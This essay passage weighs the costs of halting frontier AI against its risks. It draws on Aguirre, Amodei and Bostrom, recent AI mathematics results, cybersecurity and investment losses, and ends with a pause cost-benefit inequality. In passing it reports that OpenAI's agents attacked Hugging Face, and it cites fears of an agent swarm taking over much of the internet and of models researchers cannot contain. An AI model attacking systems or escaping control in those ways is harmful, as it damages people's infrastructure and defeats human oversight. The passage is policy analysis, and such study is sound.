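A halt would deprive people of whatever benefits stronger systems would have brought, and nobody can test for those benefits because the systems don't exist. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's promise if development stops short of superintelligence. He thinks people have barely begun to use the AI they have, and that human experts with good tools can do most of what people want from AGI. If some benefit does require AGI, he would wait for it until someone can build AGI safely.

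### Whether today's systems are enough

Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one. The slow spread of AI through companies supports his view. But Webb assumed that developers could keep refining and fine-tuning models of that size in many ways. Aguirre's compute cap would allow this work, while the MIRI draft would prohibit most of it, so Webb's forecast is weak evidence about growth under the MIRI draft.

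The main objection is that people may leave a tool unused because it isn't good enough. METR's programmers seem to have gained from AI only after it improved. If bookkeepers and lawyers are waiting for software that makes fewer mistakes, a halt would keep them waiting. Operators can fix some faults without changing the model, but these fixes help least where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

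Aguirre argues, for example, that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists who would make enormous gains with powerful tools. He also thinks stopping at such tools would benefit workers, and cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can replace whole workers.

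He acknowledges in his footnotes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task. He suggests spending half of a permitted computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of skills. Such a system might be superhuman at a few tasks and roughly human at the rest. He would therefore mainly give up the expert that works unsupervised, which some people think is the most valuable kind of AI.

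### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. This system has all three properties Aguirre wants to keep apart, so a restriction would prevent it.

Amodei expects advanced AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, now a standard method of editing genes. Scientists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but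 took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way.

He has in mind an AI that would not only analyse data but also choose the experiments, direct people or robots to carry them out, and invent new methods. Aguirre's tools would fall well behind such an AI if biology is short of good ideas, but would do nearly as well if it is mostly short of experiments, patients and time.

Amodei gives both sides some support. He doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and experiments often have to follow one another. But he thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approved the Covid mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he expects strong treatments to take about a year.

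Advanced AI might end most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years, though Amodei calls all of this guesswork. No system has yet sped up a whole field of biology in this way. Even AlphaFold had no visible effect on early drug research in its first three years.

### Patients who cannot wait

Aguirre admits that without AGI it will take longer to cure all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". He accepts it because new medicines would be of little use after a war or a social collapse, and because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. However, anyone who dies in the meantime would miss those benefits.

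Suppose a treatment would eventually save 2 million lives a year, but needs ten years to reach everyone. If scientists invent it five years late, the whole rollout starts five years late, and the total loss is 5 × 2 million, or 10 million lives. Very few of those deaths would come in the first year, so a government could easily underestimate how many lives its pause would lose.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds an entire case on such deaths, of which there are about 170,000 a day from all causes. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it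 kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Those figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, but most supporters of a halt want to build it later or leave that open. Bostrom's other models estimate how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In these models, the best delay is usually under ten years, but it is longer if people care less about the distant future or if the starting risk is very high. There is little reason to wait if safety research is hopelessly slow, or to wait long if it is very fast, because then the risk soon becomes small.

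These models use a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, or 2.5%. The actual rate is about 0.75%, since 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year in a population of roughly 8.3 billion. The constant rate therefore makes a short pause look about three times as deadly as it would be.

Old and sick people have the most to gain from getting advanced AI sooner, and Bostrom argues that poor people do too, since they have less to lose and tend to die sooner. A healthy 15-year-old can wait for a safer system. On Bostrom's account, a government that gives extra weight to the worst off would move faster.

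In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says a full judgement would need to include other factors. Future generations are the largest of these. Bostrom's 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent".

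One of Bostrom's results supports Aguirre's case. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does today. Good specialised tools could therefore make a long halt much less deadly. But Bostrom doubts that they would lower death rates quickly, because trials take time and new treatments spread slowly.

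### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He still believed in AI's benefits, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

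He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Bostrom similarly expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, so he would develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment. MIRI wants to stop before anyone has such a system, because researchers may not be able to contain it while they study it. The Hugging Face attack gives that worry some support.

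The delays Amodei has concretely offered are shorter than a year. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer total is close to what Amodei asked for in September, although developers could do other work on new models in the meantime.

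Amodei and the supporters of a halt disagree about a longer pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove his worry that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. His remaining reasons for opposing a pause would be the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

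### What only the newest models had done

By autumn 2026 mathematics offered the clearest examples of frontier models doing something new. In August OpenAI announced ten results from a version of GPT-6 Astra, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in the mathematics of symmetry. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000. An OpenAI researcher said that Astra had failed at other major problems.

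Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then proved the same result about non-sofic groups in ordinary chat windows. Apparently, nobody had given them a suitable prompt before. This is good evidence for Aguirre's view that people underuse existing models, though people learned which question was worth asking from a newer model's work.

Company announcements make it hard to tell how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the reasons, drawing mostly on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose what they spent or how much people helped. The AI's solutions may rely on ideas already in the literature, and usually no one gives the same problems to several models.

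Their own test avoids most of these flaws. Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems from the large collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had $300 per problem and no human help, and had to write its answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. OpenAI's ten successes had cost an average of about $200 each, so budget alone probably doesn't explain Astra's low score. But those were different problems, and OpenAI chose which of its results to announce.

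In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer model that it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether each result is new or important, which will take some time.

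The best-known claim of an AI discovery in biology is in dispute. In September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, the case looks more like Aguirre's experts with a good tool than Amodei's independent biologist.

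An exemption for existing models would keep most of these abilities available. A cut-off date in spring 2026 would remove Astra, and any halt would prevent its successors. Astra's lead over the other models is small, at two problems out of 68, but if it keeps growing, more will be given up each year.

### Defending computers with older tools

Like a spam filter, security software gets less useful as attackers get better tools. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Bostrom likewise lists, as one risk of a pause, longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

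How serious this is depends on who breaks the rules. Criminals using downloaded models would have about the same capabilities as the companies they attack, or slightly weaker ones. A government that secretly trained a stronger model, or never joined the agreement, could find flaws that nobody else's tools could detect. Defenders would fall further behind every month until someone discovered the project.

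Withdrawing the strongest legal models could also leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. If a law removed Astra from the market and an open-weight model with similar skills appeared in 2027, a bank's security team would be at a disadvantage against attackers using that model. An exemption for vetted defenders, similar to OpenAI's small group of testers, would avoid this. It would need strict supervision, because attackers could use the same tools to find flaws.

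Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes removing the flaws through a national programme that would use AI to rewrite existing software in forms that engineers can prove secure. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw holds however clever the attacker is, so this defence would not need updating each time attackers got a better model. At present such proofs work only for short programs, and they don't stop an employee from giving away a password.

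Frontier development is also a source of attacks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An effective halt would probably make computers safer than they would be without one, but a halt that some developers evaded might not.

### Who would lose money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, mostly in data centres and chips, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). Some of this investment would still have value after a halt, because the chips could run existing models and the companies also rent out computers for purposes unrelated to AI. But some of the buildings would stand half empty, and chips age quickly.

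AI developers are more exposed because their value depends on growth. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Investors would be paying about 20 times revenue, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to keep rising steeply.

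Founders, venture funds and employees with shares would lose money first. Ordinary savers would lose too, because pension funds own large stakes in the big technology companies and anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic. Lenders might not be repaid, and chip makers would lose orders. Builders and electricians would lose work, and some towns would lose the tax revenue expected from new data centres.

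Parekh notes that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait, so investors don't seem to mind a small delay. They would react very differently to a halt. MIRI concedes that its agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets but doesn't estimate them.

Adding the whole fall in share prices to the value of the lost products would count some of the same benefits twice, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect from those products. Money already spent on a data centre is gone whatever the government decides, so it is not a cost of the halt either. A sudden stop could, however, impose a separate cost by causing a recession, since spending of $725 billion equals about 2.4% of American output, though some of it goes abroad. Governments could soften the disruption by announcing the halt in stages, but developers would then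 have time to rush through their largest training runs.

### Putting the two sides together

The whole trade-off fits into one line. A pause is worthwhile if

Δp × L > T × B

Δp is how much the pause reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and L is what the catastrophe would destroy. T is the length of the pause in years, and B is the benefit people forgo for each year of delay. B includes only what stronger AI would add to the permitted kind, once it had spread fully. Aguirre's claim that little would be lost is a claim that B is small.

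The table measures everything in lives and assumes a ten-year pause and a catastrophe that kills all 8.3 billion people. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The first set suits someone who expects specialised tools to provide most of AI's benefits, and the second suits someone whose views are closer to those in Amodei's 2024 essay.

| | Small benefit, large risk reduction | Large benefit, small risk reduction |
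|---|---|---|
| Reduction in probability of catastrophe (Δp) | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Lives stronger AI would save each year (B) | 5 million | 30 million |
| Expected lives saved by the pause (Δp × L) | 415 million | 83 million |
| Lives lost through delay (T × B) | 50 million | 300 million |
| Is the pause worthwhile? | Yes, by about 8 to 1 | No, by nearly 4 to 1 |
| Risk reduction needed to break even | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |

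Replacing either disputed input in the second column with its value from the first reverses the answer. With a risk reduction of 5 percentage points, the pause saves 415 million lives and gives up 300 million. With a benefit of 5 million lives a year, it saves 83 million and gives up 50 million.

Δp is more uncertain than B, however. No technology can prevent more deaths in a year than would otherwise occur, so B cannot be much above 62 million at present death rates. Even at that ceiling, a ten-year pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by 7.5 percentage points. But someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that a pause would give researchers time to prevent this, might put Δp at 50 points. Someone who expects a pause to move the work to secret military projects might put it below zero, in which case no pause is worthwhile.

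The answer therefore usually depends on how much danger people think a pause would remove. The value of the lost benefits matters most to people who expect a modest reduction, perhaps 1 to 7 points over ten years, and it matters more as the pause gets longer. To be worthwhile, a 50-year halt at the ceiling would have to cut the risk by 37 points, but by only 3 points if stronger AI would save just 5 million lives a year.

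The inequality leaves out income, comfort and freedom from illness, which would all count against a pause. It also leaves out people not yet born, who would make L far larger and count strongly for a pause. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. The answer may therefore depend on who chooses the inputs, such as a 70-year-old chief executive or a parliament.

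A government can act before it settles Δp. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warn that slowing AI could deprive society of new cures and abundant robotic labour. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they still want the United States to prepare now in case it has to slow development, through measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Preparing means giving up far less than pausing would, so it can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a pause will probably never be needed.
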